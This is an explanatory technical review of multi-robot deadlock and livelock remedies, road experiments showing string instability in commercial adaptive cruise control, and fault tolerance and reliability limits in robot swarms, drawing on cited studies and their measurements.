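Engineers call the requirement that something bad never happens safety, and the requirement that something good eventually happens liveness. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) uses two trivial controllers to show that neither implies the other. One is safe because it never moves, and the other is live because it drives at full speed toward the goal and ignores all obstacles. By design, the barrier method requires the robot to satisfy a safety constraint and only optimises progress toward the goal within it. A proof that the constraint always holds therefore doesn't show whether the robot will reach its goal.

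This gap is common among methods for moving robots through doorways and crossings. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Zinage and colleagues, 2023) compares a dozen of them. Several, including the basic barrier method, prevent collisions but not deadlock. Others, such as auctions for the right of way, prevent deadlock at least under certain conditions but do not guarantee that robots avoid collisions.

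The two requirements also call for different evidence. A recording can show a collision, but no finite recording can show that a robot will never arrive, because it might start moving after the recording ends. Researchers therefore use time limits. Chandra and colleagues say a deadlock has occurred when a robot has stood still for a set time, typically a few seconds, before reaching its goal. A certifier could likewise require robots to arrive within a time limit that a test can check, such as ten minutes.

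Liveness also depends more on what other machines do than safety does. A robot can often stay safe by stopping, but no controller can guarantee arrival if other machines trap the robot in a corner. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* therefore recommends carefully defining the interference that a robot must be able to handle. For example, the definition might include crossing the robot's path but exclude trapping it.

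### Livelock and circular waiting

Robots can also get stuck in a livelock, in which they keep moving in response to one another but make no progress. Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, gives the example of two warehouse machines that need the same shelf. Each detects a possible collision and retreats to let the other pass, then both try again, and the cycle repeats endlessly. Müller uses "oscillation" only for cases in which the same pattern recurs, but a livelock can also consist of evasive manoeuvres that keep changing.

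A monitor that only checks for stationary robots will miss a livelock. *db-LaCAM* (2025), a planner for groups of robots, instead tracks each robot's estimated remaining cost to its goal. If the estimate alternately rises and falls, the planner treats the robot as livelocked and considers a more varied set of movements for it, including sideways ones.

Robots can deadlock even when livelock is impossible. In *Distributed motion coordination for multi-robot systems under LTL specifications* (2021), a robot that cannot find a way to complete its task stops until it finds one. This prevents livelock because no robot keeps moving without making progress, but robots can still wait forever. The paper suggests detecting deadlock with a maximum waiting time.

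A third kind of blockage comes from circular waiting. Imagine four vehicles at a small crossroads, each occupying one quarter of it and needing the quarter ahead, where the next vehicle stands. Müller applies to warehouses four conditions that computer scientists set out in 1971, all of which must hold for such a deadlock:

- only one user at a time can occupy a resource, here a piece of floor
- users keep what they have while they wait for more
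- nobody can take a resource away from its user
- the users form a circle in which each waits for something the next one holds

Robots that avoid collisions normally meet the first three conditions, since they do not share space, they occupy floor space while they wait and they do not push one another away. Unless a robot can back out, the only remaining way to avoid blocking is to prevent the circle. Two robots face to face in a corridor too narrow for passing form a circle of two. On an open floor, with free space on both sides, a small sideways movement would let them pass. In the corridor, one robot has to reverse away from its goal, and a controller that only corrects a command toward the goal will not produce that command.

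### Random perturbations

The simplest remedy is to add a small random movement when robots get stuck. This requires no communication or agreement between robots, and Chandra and colleagues note that it extends to many robots, though they take longer routes than necessary. But Grover and colleagues point out that the robots then return to the same controller that led them into deadlock, so they may deadlock again, and that the random movement itself can bring them too close together. By the geometry above, random movement should free two robots almost every time, but three in a triangle much less reliably.

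### Priorities and traffic rules

A fixed order of priority gives a firmer result. In *Integrated Task and Motion Planning for Multiple Robots* (2016), every robot has a unique identity, and when several come close together, the one with the highest priority moves while the others wait. Because there are finitely many robots and no ties, at least one robot always has the highest priority, and no other can take its turn. The paper uses this to prove that its coordination method does not lead to livelock. The robots must know each other's identities and accept the ranking. If a robot breaks down and can no longer move, lower-ranked robots may keep waiting for it.

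Traffic rules such as keeping to the right do not require robots to have identities. According to Chandra and colleagues, such rules perform better than random perturbations and some have formal guarantees, but many do not extend beyond three robots. First come, first served is easy to implement but causes long waits when several robots arrive together. Auctions and reservations need a shared system to take bids or bookings.

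These rules fail if the robots do not share them. If one robot dodges to its own right and the robot facing it dodges to its own left, both move to the same side and still block each other. Yet each could pass every test among robots of its own make. *LiveNet* (2024) reports that most current methods depend on cooperation arranged in advance and often falter among unpredictable agents.

### Coordinated detours

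Grover and colleagues let the deadlock happen and then resolve it. Once a robot's velocity has fallen almost to zero, the robots switch to a second controller, which rotates them around their common centre, exactly the minimum distance apart, until they have swapped places. They then drive straight to their goals without getting any closer to each other. Grover and colleagues prove that two robots stay safe, do not deadlock again and reach their goals, provided that the goals are further apart than the minimum distance. The proof extends to three robots only when they deadlock in a triangle with every pair at the minimum distance. All the robots must switch to the second controller and rotate in the same direction, because the manoeuvre fixes their movements relative to one another.

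*Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that starts the detour before the robots stop. Each robot calculates a risk value from the positions and speeds of the others. As the risk rises, the controller gradually replaces the real goal with a rotated one, which adds the sideways component that the desired velocity lacks when robots meet head-on. A second barrier function keeps the robots out of the alignment that a deadlock requires. The paper proves that robots do not deadlock if they do not start in that alignment. The proof assumes that each robot knows the state of all the others and that each pair splits responsibility for avoiding collisions into shares that add up to one. It rules out a standstill but does not establish when the robots will arrive.

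In a simulation of four robots swapping places, the robots stalled after about 70 time steps with the ordinary barrier method, but all four reached their goals with the new one. Zhang and colleagues also simulated up to 12 agents and ran four real robots around a fixed obstacle. An external camera system gave the real robots one another's positions. This satisfies the assumption about shared knowledge, but such a system would not be available on most streets.

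### Changing speed instead of direction

Robots whose paths cross can often avoid both collision and deadlock if one arrives a little earlier. Chandra and colleagues calculate how large the change of speed must be. Take two robots of length l at the same distance d from a doorway and moving at almost the same speed. The first must travel d + l to clear the doorway in the time that the other needs to cover d, so one of them has to change its speed by a factor of at least

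1 + l/d

This is 1.1 at ten robot lengths from the door and 2 at one length, so acting early disturbs the robots much less. The method needs no central control except when two speeds are exactly equal. A central auction then decides which robot goes first, so even this largely independent method sometimes needs an agreed procedure.

Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard (2026), in *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments*, resolve conflicts without auctions, communication or preset priorities. Each robot has an internal variable that depends on which robot is likely to reach the crossing first. The robot speeds up when the variable is positive and slows down when it is negative. When a conflict becomes urgent, the controllers amplify small differences in arrival time until the robots have a clear order. A tie remains possible but is unstable, much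 like the balance between two robots that meet head-on. Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard prove that any finite number of robots will keep their distance at all times and clear every conflict in finite time.

That guarantee assumes that every robot runs the same controller, can sense far enough ahead and can resolve the conflict by changing speed. It also requires some small asymmetry to break a tie, which sensor noise normally provides. And it excludes head-on meetings. The stretch of path that two robots compete for extends on either side of the crossing point by

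minimum distance / sin(crossing angle)

If the minimum distance is 1 metre, this is 1 metre for paths that cross at right angles and 5.8 metres for paths that cross at 10 degrees, and it grows without limit as the paths become parallel. Robots that meet head-on need a separate planner to give them new routes.

### Yielding preferences

*A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) keeps the barrier function but changes what the controller optimises. The controller still tries to stay close to the desired commands, but it also uses a table of preferences, the yielding matrix, which records which robot in each pair should give way and how strongly. These preferences influence the choice among safe commands, so that two robots in identical positions receive different ones. They do not alter the safety constraint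 or fix the order of crossing.

To avoid deadlock, at least one robot must have preference over every other robot, and each robot's own controller must command it to accelerate whenever all of them are standing still. If all the robots stopped, the braking term in the constraint would vanish, because braking has no effect at zero speed. The favoured robot would then receive a positive acceleration, ending the standstill. The paper defines a standstill as deadlock only if no robot has cleared the conflict zone. Once the favoured robot has cleared it, one of the remaining robots would need preference over the rest, which a complete ranking provides.

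This method requires more agreement than any of the others, because a central controller collects the state of every robot and sets every acceleration. The robots also have to be identical and stay in straight corridors that meet at a single zone. The simulations had only two robots, which started at rest 30 metres from the centre. Swapping their preferences reversed their crossing order. When the favoured robot broke down 10 metres before the centre, the other went first, so a breakdown does not necessarily hold up the rest as it can under a strict ranking. But if the favoured robot breaks down inside the zone, the other stops at the edge and waits.

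## Experiments with real vehicles

Human drivers also amplify small speed changes, so automated cars have to be judged against how people drive. In 2008 the physicist Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues put 22 cars on a circular track 230 metres around, with no bottleneck to cause a jam, and asked the drivers to go steadily at 30 km/h. Traffic flowed freely at first. Then small changes of speed passed back from car to car and grew until some cars briefly stood still, according to *An accident?* (2008), a press release from the Institute of Physics. *Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model*, in the mathematics magazine Plus, adds that other drivers sped up to 40 km/h to catch the car in front.

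*Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, 2009) reports that the jam in the same experiment took roughly ten minutes to form. An observer who left after five minutes would have recorded smooth traffic.

Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, then measured how crowded a road has to be for traffic to jam. In a baseball stadium, 52 students took turns driving between 10 and 40 identical small cars around a 314-metre ring, with a target speed of 30 km/h. Traffic stayed smooth with 25 cars and jammed with 28 or more, although with 28 to 30 cars smooth flow also occurred at the same density. The average gap between bumpers was about 8.7 metres with 25 cars and 7.3 metres with 28, a difference of less than a metre and a half.

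These thresholds come almost entirely from the second day of the experiment, because Tadaki and colleagues left most of the first day's sessions out of the analysis. On the first day the students drove so cautiously that their speeds did not become more uneven as the number of cars on the ring rose, even at 40. Whether a jam forms therefore depends on more than density.

### Seven production cars from 2018

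Gunter and colleagues tested whether the adaptive cruise control (ACC) on ordinary cars does any better. They drove seven 2018 models from two manufacturers for more than 1,200 miles. Besides making the sudden dips in speed described earlier, the lead car alternated between 55 and 49 mph and then between 55 and 45 mph, holding each speed for at least 30 seconds. It also sped up and slowed down in steps of 5 mph, once at moderate speeds and once at high speeds. The researchers fitted the standard cruise-control law to part of the data from the oscillation between 55 and 49 mph and checked the fit against the other recordings.

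They tested each model at its shortest and longest following settings and found all fourteen combinations string-unstable. The table below applies the condition derived earlier, k1·t² + 2·k2·t ≥ 2, to their fitted values.

| Car | Make | Time gap, closest | Condition, closest | Time gap, longest | Condition, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size sedan | 1 | 0.82 s | 0.59 | 2.05 s | 0.74 |
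| Compact sedan | 1 | 0.73 s | 0.30 | 2.02 s | 0.56 |
| Hybrid hatchback | 1 | 0.91 s | 0.51 | 1.99 s | 0.67 |
| Compact SUV | 1 | 0.54 s | 0.32 | 1.85 s | 0.89 |
| Compact SUV | 2 | 1.13 s | 0.44 | 1.79 s | 0.68 |
| Mid-size SUV | 2 | 0.70 s | 0.30 | 1.73 s | 0.69 |
| Full-size SUV | 2 | 0.55 s | 0.30 | 1.76 s | 0.60 |

Even the best setting reaches less than half of the required 2. The table leaves out sensor delay, which makes the requirement stricter. The delay also explains a result from the simulations that Gunter and colleagues ran with the fitted models. For almost every car, a disturbance grew more slowly at the longest setting, but for the second make's compact SUV it grew at nearly the same rate at both settings. That car's fitted delay was twice as long at the longest setting. With the delay included, its two values are 0.25 and 0.28, so the extra distance made almost no difference.

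The car models differed widely in how long a platoon could be before it failed. Gunter and colleagues ended each simulation when a car fell below its system's minimum speed or hit the car ahead. This happened with the mid-size SUV, at its closest following setting, in any platoon of more than four vehicles. It did not happen with the hybrid hatchback in platoons of up to 15, but every model failed in longer ones.

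The platoon test described earlier used seven of the full-size sedans to check one of these predictions on the road. After the leader dropped from 50 to 44 mph, each follower braked harder than the one before it, until the last car slowed so much that its ACC switched off, which the simulation had not predicted.

The fitted model thus predicted better performance than the real platoon showed, probably because of the data used to fit it. The researchers had fitted it to a slow oscillation, in which the leader held each speed for half a minute. Its typical speed error for the sedan was 0.09 m/s on those recordings but 0.36 m/s on the sudden dips, and the platoon test began with a sudden dip. A narrow pass in a two-car test would therefore need confirmation in a longer line of cars.

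### Earlier cars and longer gaps

The same pattern had appeared five years earlier in cars of a different make. For *Modeling cooperative and autonomous adaptive cruise control dynamic responses using experimental data* (2014), Milanés and Shladover drove four identical Infiniti sedans in a line on public roads, with the factory ACC at its shortest time gap of 1.1 seconds. The lead car changed speed between 25.5 and 29.5 m/s four times, more abruptly each time. The second car overshot these changes slightly, and each car behind it overshot more than the one ahead.

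Milanés, Shladover and colleagues (2014) report in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control in Real Traffic Situations* that in the last cycle the leader braked at 0.1 g, a tenth of the acceleration of gravity, and the fourth car braked at 0.3 g. The sedan's controller limits deceleration to 0.28 g, so the fourth car was already braking about as hard as its cruise control could. If a fifth car had needed to brake even harder, it would have reached that limit, and either the gap would have shrunk or the driver would have had to brake.

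Milanés and Shladover also calculated that a tenth car would come to a complete stop if all the drivers left their ACC on. Nobody tested this with ten cars, and drivers would probably not leave it on, since the test drivers already found the oscillations in the fourth car unacceptable for normal use. The manufacturer had designed this system with string stability in mind, and it was more stable than some of its competitors.

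A 2015 electric sedan gave a more mixed result. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, tested it with nine speed programmes at its shortest and longest following settings. Both settings were string-unstable. But when they simulated a line of 15 of these cars at the longest setting, the disturbance from the leader's sudden braking weakened from car to car. It started to grow again only in lines of more than about 30 cars.

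The car's response to different frequencies explains this. At the longest setting, it damps every oscillation with a cycle shorter than about 53 seconds and amplifies slower ones by at most 4.5 percent. A brief braking event consists mostly of fast components, which fade within a few cars. The slow components start small and become noticeable only after many cars. At the closest setting, the car amplifies all oscillations with cycles longer than about 18 seconds, by up to 15 percent, and the same braking event grew along the simulated line of 15 cars. The term "string-unstable" therefore includes designs that cause trouble within five cars as well as designs that cause it only in lines longer than most drivers will ever join.

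The result for the longest setting is also less certain. In *Modeling and assessing adaptive cruise control stability*, Stern, Gunter and Work refitted the same recordings using only string-stable models. At the closest setting this made the fit 26 percent worse, strong evidence that the car is unstable there. At the longest setting it made the fit only 7 percent worse, although the fitted values had to change substantially. An examiner who found a 7 percent difference in one set of recordings would be wise to collect more before failing the car.

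Shi and Li (2021), in *Empirical study on car-following characteristics of commercial automated vehicles*, ran 80 two-car tests in Florida with two Lincoln sedans from 2016 and 2017, at all four of their gap settings. The cars amplified disturbances less at longer gaps, but Shi and Li calculated that a string-stable gap would be so long that other drivers would keep cutting in. They suggest this may be why manufacturers sell unstable systems, since buyers notice a long gap on every trip but notice amplification only when several such cars happen to drive in a row. They had no evidence from the manufacturers themselves.

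They also found that their simple linear model held only for a rather narrow range of speed changes by the lead car. Beyond that range, other control functions, such as hard emergency braking, probably take over.

### Lines of different makes

Lines of identical cars are convenient for research but rare on real roads. AA4CC (2019), a research group at the Czech Technical University, came closer to ordinary traffic by publicly inviting owners of cars with ACC to drive in a line along a two-kilometre airport taxiway. In one run the leader slowed from 60 to 50 km/h, waited about five seconds and returned to 60. Toward the back, cars slowed to 30 km/h and then accelerated sharply to about 80.

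The upper figure may understate the instability, because the drivers had set their cruising speed to 80 km/h, which their systems would not normally exceed. The experiment confirms that mixing cars of different makes does not by itself prevent amplification. The group had no time to test the cars one by one, so it could not identify which were responsible, and it does not state how many took part.

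The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has published further recordings of lines of ACC cars, including lines of mixed makes, in a dataset called OpenACC. Shi and Li cite seven earlier field studies of commercial systems, two of them by researchers from that centre, and say that all seven found string instability.

Results from different countries and research groups agree. A 2003 test of three ACC cars, quoted in the electric-sedan study by Gunter and colleagues, also predicted substantial overshoots in speed and distance. But the newest cars in any of these experiments date from 2019 or before, so the results do not establish how cars sold in 2026 behave. The theory allows for a manufacturer to shorten the sensor delay or strengthen the car's response to speed differences. A regulator could test current cars cheaply with the two-car method, which needs only two vehicles, satellite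 positioning and a quiet road.

### The missing comparison with people

None of these experiments tested human drivers in the same way as the ACC cars. Gunter and colleagues caution that commercial systems may amplify disturbances less than people do, and so improve traffic despite being unstable. AA4CC give reasons for expecting either result. Machines react quickly and consistently, but a person can see brake lights several cars ahead, or roadworks, and slow down early. Vanderbilt University's *Road test proves adaptive cruise control can add to traffic jam problem* also notes that the sensors cannot detect anything beyond the car immediately in front.

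The ring experiments cannot fill this gap because their drivers went at about 30 km/h with seven or eight metres between cars, while the ACC cars drove mostly at motorway speeds and much farther apart. Milanés and Shladover judged the behaviour of their fourth car considerably worse than a human driver would be likely to tolerate, but they based this on what the test drivers said. A line of human drivers following the same lead car would have been a firmer basis. The available evidence supports the claim that these ACC systems fail to prevent phantom jams, but it does not establish whether they cause more of them than human drivers do.

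### Adding radio

The most direct road test of a remedy used the same four Infinitis. Milanés and colleagues fitted them with radios and a cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) system that they had designed. Nissan, which made the cars, sponsored the project. Each car received the latest speed command from the car ahead before that car had visibly responded to it. Each car also corrected its distance to the car ahead and, more gently, to the leader.

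The overshoots disappeared when the CACC cars followed the same lead-car programme. When the leader braked at 0.1 g, the fourth car braked less hard. The CACC cars did this with a time gap of only 0.6 seconds, about half that of the factory ACC, even though the theory predicts that shorter gaps make amplification worse.

Milanés and Shladover summarised how the fourth car's speed followed the leader's in two fitted formulas:

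with radio: 1 / (2.47·s + 1)

with factory ACC: 0.2·e^(−5.02·s) / (s² + 0.05·s + 0.2)

The first never exceeds 1 at any frequency, so the fourth car follows a smoothed copy of the leader's speed, a couple of seconds late. The second peaks at about 9, for oscillations with a 14-second cycle. The peaks for the second and third ACC cars are 1.3 and 2.3. The figure of 9 is rough because the fourth car's behaviour was hard to fit, but the peaks clearly rise from car to car.

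The researchers also tested a cut-in, an ordinary disturbance that never occurs in a closed platoon. A car without radio pulled in front of a CACC car, reducing its time gap from 1.1 seconds to 0.42, and pulled out again about 20 seconds later. The CACC car restored its gap each time without exceeding 0.2 g, which the researchers regard as comfortable.

The test conditions were mild. The team kept speed changes small for safety because the cars were driving among other traffic. Hardly any radio messages were lost, and the study did not examine the effect of losing them, which matters a great deal for cars following 0.6 seconds apart. All four cars also ran identical software. In a 2011 competition in the Netherlands, different European institutions tried to run nine vehicles as a cooperative platoon, and unreliable communication emerged as one of the main obstacles to bringing the technology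 to market.

### One controlled car among twenty drivers

Radio helps only when several neighbouring cars have it. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested a remedy that needs only one equipped car. In Arizona, they repeated Sugiyama's experiment on a 260-metre ring with 21 or 22 cars. One car could control its own speed while a person steered. The researchers told the other drivers to drive as in rush-hour traffic and to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that they would not smooth out the waves themselves.

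In each run a wave formed within three minutes. The special car then began to drive at roughly the average speed of the traffic. A driver caught in a wave speeds up, catches the car in front and brakes again. A car at the average speed covers the same distance in the same time. The gap ahead of it opens when the others speed up and closes when they slow down, so the cars behind it never meet the wave.

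The car still needs a rule for when the gap gets too short. The controller in the first experiment, called FollowerStopper, uses three boundary distances, each calculated as

base distance + (closing speed)² / (2·deceleration)

The car drives at the target speed when the gap to the car ahead is above the largest threshold, and stops when the gap is below the smallest. In between, it blends the target speed with the speed of the car ahead so that its commanded speed never jumps. In the first experiment, an outside observer chose the target speed. In the second, a trained driver held the target speed by watching the speedometer, and in the third, a fully automatic controller estimated the average speed from the car's own recent speeds.

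The table compares the traffic while the first wave was active with the best period under control.

| | FollowerStopper | Trained driver | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars on the ring | 21 | 21 | 22 |
| Standard deviation of speed, m/s | 3.31 → 0.64 | 2.36 → 1.19 | 3.85 → 1.74 |
| Excessive braking, events per car per km | 8.58 → 0.12 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 9.66 → 2.47 |
| Fuel, litres per 100 km | 24.6 → 14.1 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 29.0 → 20.9 |
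| Traffic flow, cars per hour | 1,827 → 2,085 | 1,828 → 2,008 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

The evidence for the smoothing effect is convincing because, in both experiments that included a return to normal driving, the wave weakened after control began and returned after control ended. A trained person produced much of the same smoothing, so the benefit comes from the driving style and does not require automation.

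The size of the effect is less certain. Each column describes one run of under ten minutes, and the best period for FollowerStopper lasted 55 seconds. When the observer set the same target speed again, the standard deviation of speed was 1.14 m/s, nearly twice the earlier value. The gain in traffic flow is the weakest result. In the first experiment, the highest flow, 2,133 cars per hour, came after the human driver had taken over again. In the third, the flow had been 2,160 before the wave formed and did not recover while the controller was active.

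The traffic was also sensitive to the special car's target speed. It was calm at 7.5 m/s, but when the observer raised the target to 8 m/s, slightly faster than the traffic could flow, the special car kept catching up with the car ahead and a wave formed again. This small change to one car's setting affected how twenty others drove, but a certifier who examined that car alone would have no reason to prefer one setting to the other.

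Drivers on a single-lane ring also cannot change lanes, which is the most obvious way for this remedy to fail. On a motorway, drivers in the next lane may move into the gap that absorbs a wave, and each lane change can start a new wave. Stern and colleagues call this the central challenge for roads with several lanes.

### From the ring to a motorway

Several of the same researchers later took on that challenge as part of a research consortium called CIRCLES. In November 2022 the consortium put 100 cars with experimental cruise control into the morning traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. This trial was far larger than the others, and the commuters around the cars had received no instructions and could change lanes as they liked.

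That realism weakens the comparison. On the ring, the researchers could switch one car's controller on and off and watch the same drivers respond within a minute. On a motorway, the number of cars, the weather and the minor incidents vary from morning to morning, so researchers have to separate the effect of 100 cars from ordinary variation among the many thousands around them. The cars also ran software written to calm traffic, so even a clear success would show what cruise control could do but provide little evidence about the systems that manufacturers sell.

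### Evidence about crashes

No experiment with production cars measured how amplification affects the number of crashes, and none tried to cause a crash. The researchers recorded speeds, gaps and braking, so the risk of a collision has to be inferred from those measurements. The simulated collisions mentioned earlier are a poor guide to that risk, because real cars have emergency braking. These tests don't show how well emergency braking would work in the seventh or tenth car of a line that is already braking hard.

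The lines were also short and mostly uniform. The experiments covered only a few manufacturers, and the lead cars mostly changed speed by 10 to 20 mph or less on flat, straight roads. The finding is consistent within those limits, but one well-documented string-stable production car would show that the problem is avoidable at an acceptable gap.

The platoon test of the 2018 sedans recorded one safety-relevant event, when the last car's system switched off. The driver had to take over just as the disturbance was largest, in a car that had been braking harder than any ahead of it. Unlike a commuter in the same position, that driver knew a test was under way, could hear the support team's announcements by radio, and had a chase car behind that kept a generous distance.

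## Experiments with robot swarms

Robot swarms have a reputation for surviving faults. No leader or central computer can fail, and when one robot drops out, an identical one can take its place. As O'Keeffe, Tarapore and colleagues (2018) recount in *Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms*, criteria that Şahin proposed in 2004 treat robustness as something swarms possess by nature. The simplest reliability formula seems to agree. Suppose each of N robots fails independently with probability p, and a single working robot can finish the job. The swarm then succeeds with probability

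1 − p^N

Experiments have found swarms in which one working robot is not enough to complete the task and a failed robot disturbs the others. The chance that such a swarm fails can't be calculated by multiplying the robots' individual chances of failure. For ten robots that each have a 10 percent chance of failing, that calculation gives only one failure in ten billion attempts.

### Which faults harm a swarm

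Winfield and Nembrini studied a swarm that has to find and surround an object, as marine robots might one day surround an oil spill. The object carries a beacon. A robot that detects the beacon turns back whenever it loses radio contact with any neighbour, while the others tolerate some losses. This difference makes the swarm drift toward the beacon. The table gives the effect of each of the six faults they considered.

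| What fails in one robot | Effect on the swarm |
|---|---|
| Motors | Holds the swarm back whenever it has to move |
| Radio | The robot wanders off and becomes a moving obstacle |
| Collision sensors | The robot may hit obstacles or the target |
| Beacon sensor | Practically none |
| Control software | The robot wanders off or, at worst, stands still and holds the swarm back |
| Everything, as in a power failure | None, apart from the loss of the robot |

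Of the 30 combinations of fault and group behaviour, six had serious effects, nine had minor effects and 15 had none. The serious cases all involved failed motors or the worst kind of software fault, and all occurred in behaviours that require the swarm to move. A robot with failed motors does no harm while the swarm is stationary, because it continues to relay messages like any other member.

Winfield and Nembrini concluded that swarms deserve to be called robust, though less so against partial failures. Their count of combinations only weakly supports this, because it ignores how often each fault occurs. They say the motor drive is probably the least reliable part of the robot, so motor failure, the most harmful fault, may also be the most common. The analysis was also largely qualitative and covered faults in only a few robots, which they conservatively put at under 5 percent of the swarm.

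### Why a partly working robot does more harm

A robot whose motors have failed still signals, so its neighbours keep turning back to it, an effect researchers call anchoring. The swarm breaks free only if its drift toward the beacon is stronger than the attraction of the stationary robot. Even then, a healthy robot may stay behind and keep circling the failed one.

A flat battery can leave a robot in this state, stopped but still signalling. In *An Immune-Inspired Swarm Aggregation Algorithm for Self-Healing Swarm Robotic Systems*, Timmis, Ismail and colleagues (2016) let four e-pucks, small two-wheeled laboratory robots, drive until they stopped. The robots' lights kept signalling for another 26 to 30 minutes. A robot that runs out of power may therefore spend about half an hour in the most harmful condition before its signals also stop and it becomes harmless.

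Other partial failures spread through messages. *Proactive—reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (Oğuz, Garone and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a single robot severely disrupted a whole swarm by sending false information. The paper adds that redundancy can make matters worse when faulty robots physically obstruct the others.

### The beacon trials

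Bjerknes and Winfield measured anchoring in ten real e-puck robots that had to travel together to an infrared beacon. Each robot moved away from neighbours that came too close. After 2.5 seconds without needing to do this, it turned toward its estimate of the swarm's centre. Its sensor could detect the beacon's light but not its direction, and the robots in front shaded those behind. Robots in the light kept slightly more distance from their neighbours than robots in the shade, and this difference moved the group toward the beacon at about 12 centimetres a minute.

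The robots could find the beacon only in a group of at least five, so it is wrong to assume that one surviving robot is enough.

The researchers then induced faults in one or two robots at once and timed how long the rest took to get clear of them. They ran each case ten times. The first row of the table is a hypothetical baseline, the time the swarm would have needed to leave a robot behind if the failure had not slowed the swarm.

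| Induced fault | Mean time to get clear | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline without delay | 328 s | 174 s |
| One robot completely dead | 387 s | 132 s |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 s | 172 s |
| One robot with dead motors only | 879 s | 417 s |
| Two robots with dead motors only | 1,279 s | not calculated |

One robot that failed completely delayed the swarm by about a minute, which is less than the normal variation between runs. One robot whose motors alone failed delayed it by more than nine minutes. With two such robots, six of ten runs succeeded, and even in those, up to three healthy robots stayed behind. In the worst of these runs, the swarm lost two faulty and three healthy robots, leaving only the minimum of five that the task requires.

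Timmis and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simulation of ten robots that could still signal but not drive once their power ran low. When one or two robots lost power, the swarm arrived late. When three did, the others gathered around them and had not reached the beacon when the run ended after 1,000 seconds. The threshold was slightly higher than in the laboratory, but in both a minority of the robots could stop the rest.

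### Reliability falls as the swarm grows

A simple calculation shows why size can make this worse. Suppose each robot has a 1 percent chance of being in a harmful state, independently of the others. A group of 10 then contains no harmful robot with probability 0.99^10, or 90 percent. For a group of 100 the probability is 0.99^100, or 37 percent. Winfield and Nembrini combined this with the usual benefit of spare robots in one formula:

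reliability = (1 − p1)^N − p6^N

Here p1 is the probability that a robot's motors have failed, and p6 is the probability that the robot has failed completely. A larger swarm is less likely to lose every robot but more likely to contain an anchor. With p1 = 0.001 and p6 = 0.1, the second effect outweighs the first from the fourth robot on, which explains the small ideal size mentioned earlier.

That formula treats a single anchor as fatal, although real swarms often break free. Bjerknes and Winfield therefore built a model that includes escape. It starts from a standard formula for systems that need at least k of their N parts:

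reliability = Σ (from i = k to N) C(N, i) · q^i · (1 − q)^(N − i), with q = e^(−t/M)

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots out of N, and q is the probability that a robot still works after time t. M is the average time before a robot fails. The analysis uses eight hours for M, a figure other researchers obtained by tracking 13 robots from three manufacturers. If failed robots did no harm, k would be 5, and the reliability of a ten-robot swarm would start to drop rapidly after about 100 minutes.

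For robots with dead motors they changed two inputs. They set k at 90 percent of N, because the ten e-pucks always recovered from one such failure but not always from two. They set t to the time the swarm needs to escape. Larger swarms of this type move more slowly, with speed falling as 1/√N, and they are wider, with diameter growing as √N. On average the swarm has to travel half its diameter to leave a failed robot behind, so the escape time grows in proportion to N. The measured 879 seconds for ten robots gives

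t = 87.9 s × N

Because more robots are exposed for longer, the number of further failures during an escape therefore grows roughly as N², while the number the swarm can tolerate grows only as N. The table shows the formula's results for four swarm sizes.

| Robots | Escape time | Expected failures in that time | Failures tolerated | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 min | 0.3 | 1 | 0.97 |
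| 20 | 29 min | 1.2 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 59 min | 4.6 | 4 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 147 min | 26 | 10 | below 0.001 |

More dependable robots raise the limit on swarm size but do not remove it. In the same model, raising M from 8 to 24 hours increases the largest swarm with a reliability of 0.9 from about 20 robots to 70.

The exact numbers should be given little trust. The model underestimates reliability by treating every failure as the worst kind, but overestimates it by using the escape time for a single faulty robot even when several fail. It also extrapolates from ten robots, assumes a circular swarm, and uses a failure rate taken from other machines. Bjerknes and Winfield accept that the true reliability may be somewhat higher or lower, but maintain that this swarm must stop working at some size. Their argument holds as long as escape takes longer in a bigger swarm.

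### Faults in open and crowded spaces

Robots in a foraging swarm don't have to move together. Each one searches for items and carries them back to a base, so a faulty robot has fewer ways to hold up the others. *Anticipating Degradation* describes simulations of this task with 5, 10 and 20 wheeled robots in an arena 10 metres square. Motors or sensors wore out in 20, 40 or 60 percent of the robots, usually within the first five of 15 simulated minutes. One version of the arena was open, and in the other, robots had to pass through one of three corridors, each 2 metres wide and 5 metres long.

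The robots also navigated in two ways. In some runs they always knew their position. In others they could locate themselves only through an unbroken chain of robots leading back to the base, and they stopped when the chain broke. The table gives the median number of items each healthy robot collected when some other robots' motors failed.

| Arena and navigation | Robots | No faults | 20% faulty | 40% faulty | 60% faulty |
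|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, position known | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| Corridors, position known | 10 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Corridors, chain needed | 10 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corridors, chain needed | 20 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

In the open arena, the swarm was as robust as swarms are reputed to be. The faulty robots collected almost nothing, but the others kept working normally. In the corridors, the effect depended on where a robot failed. A robot that stopped inside a corridor could block those behind it, while one that stopped outside reduced traffic, so some healthy robots collected more than before. The swarm still collected less overall. With four of ten robots faulty, the medians imply a total of about 52 items instead of 60.

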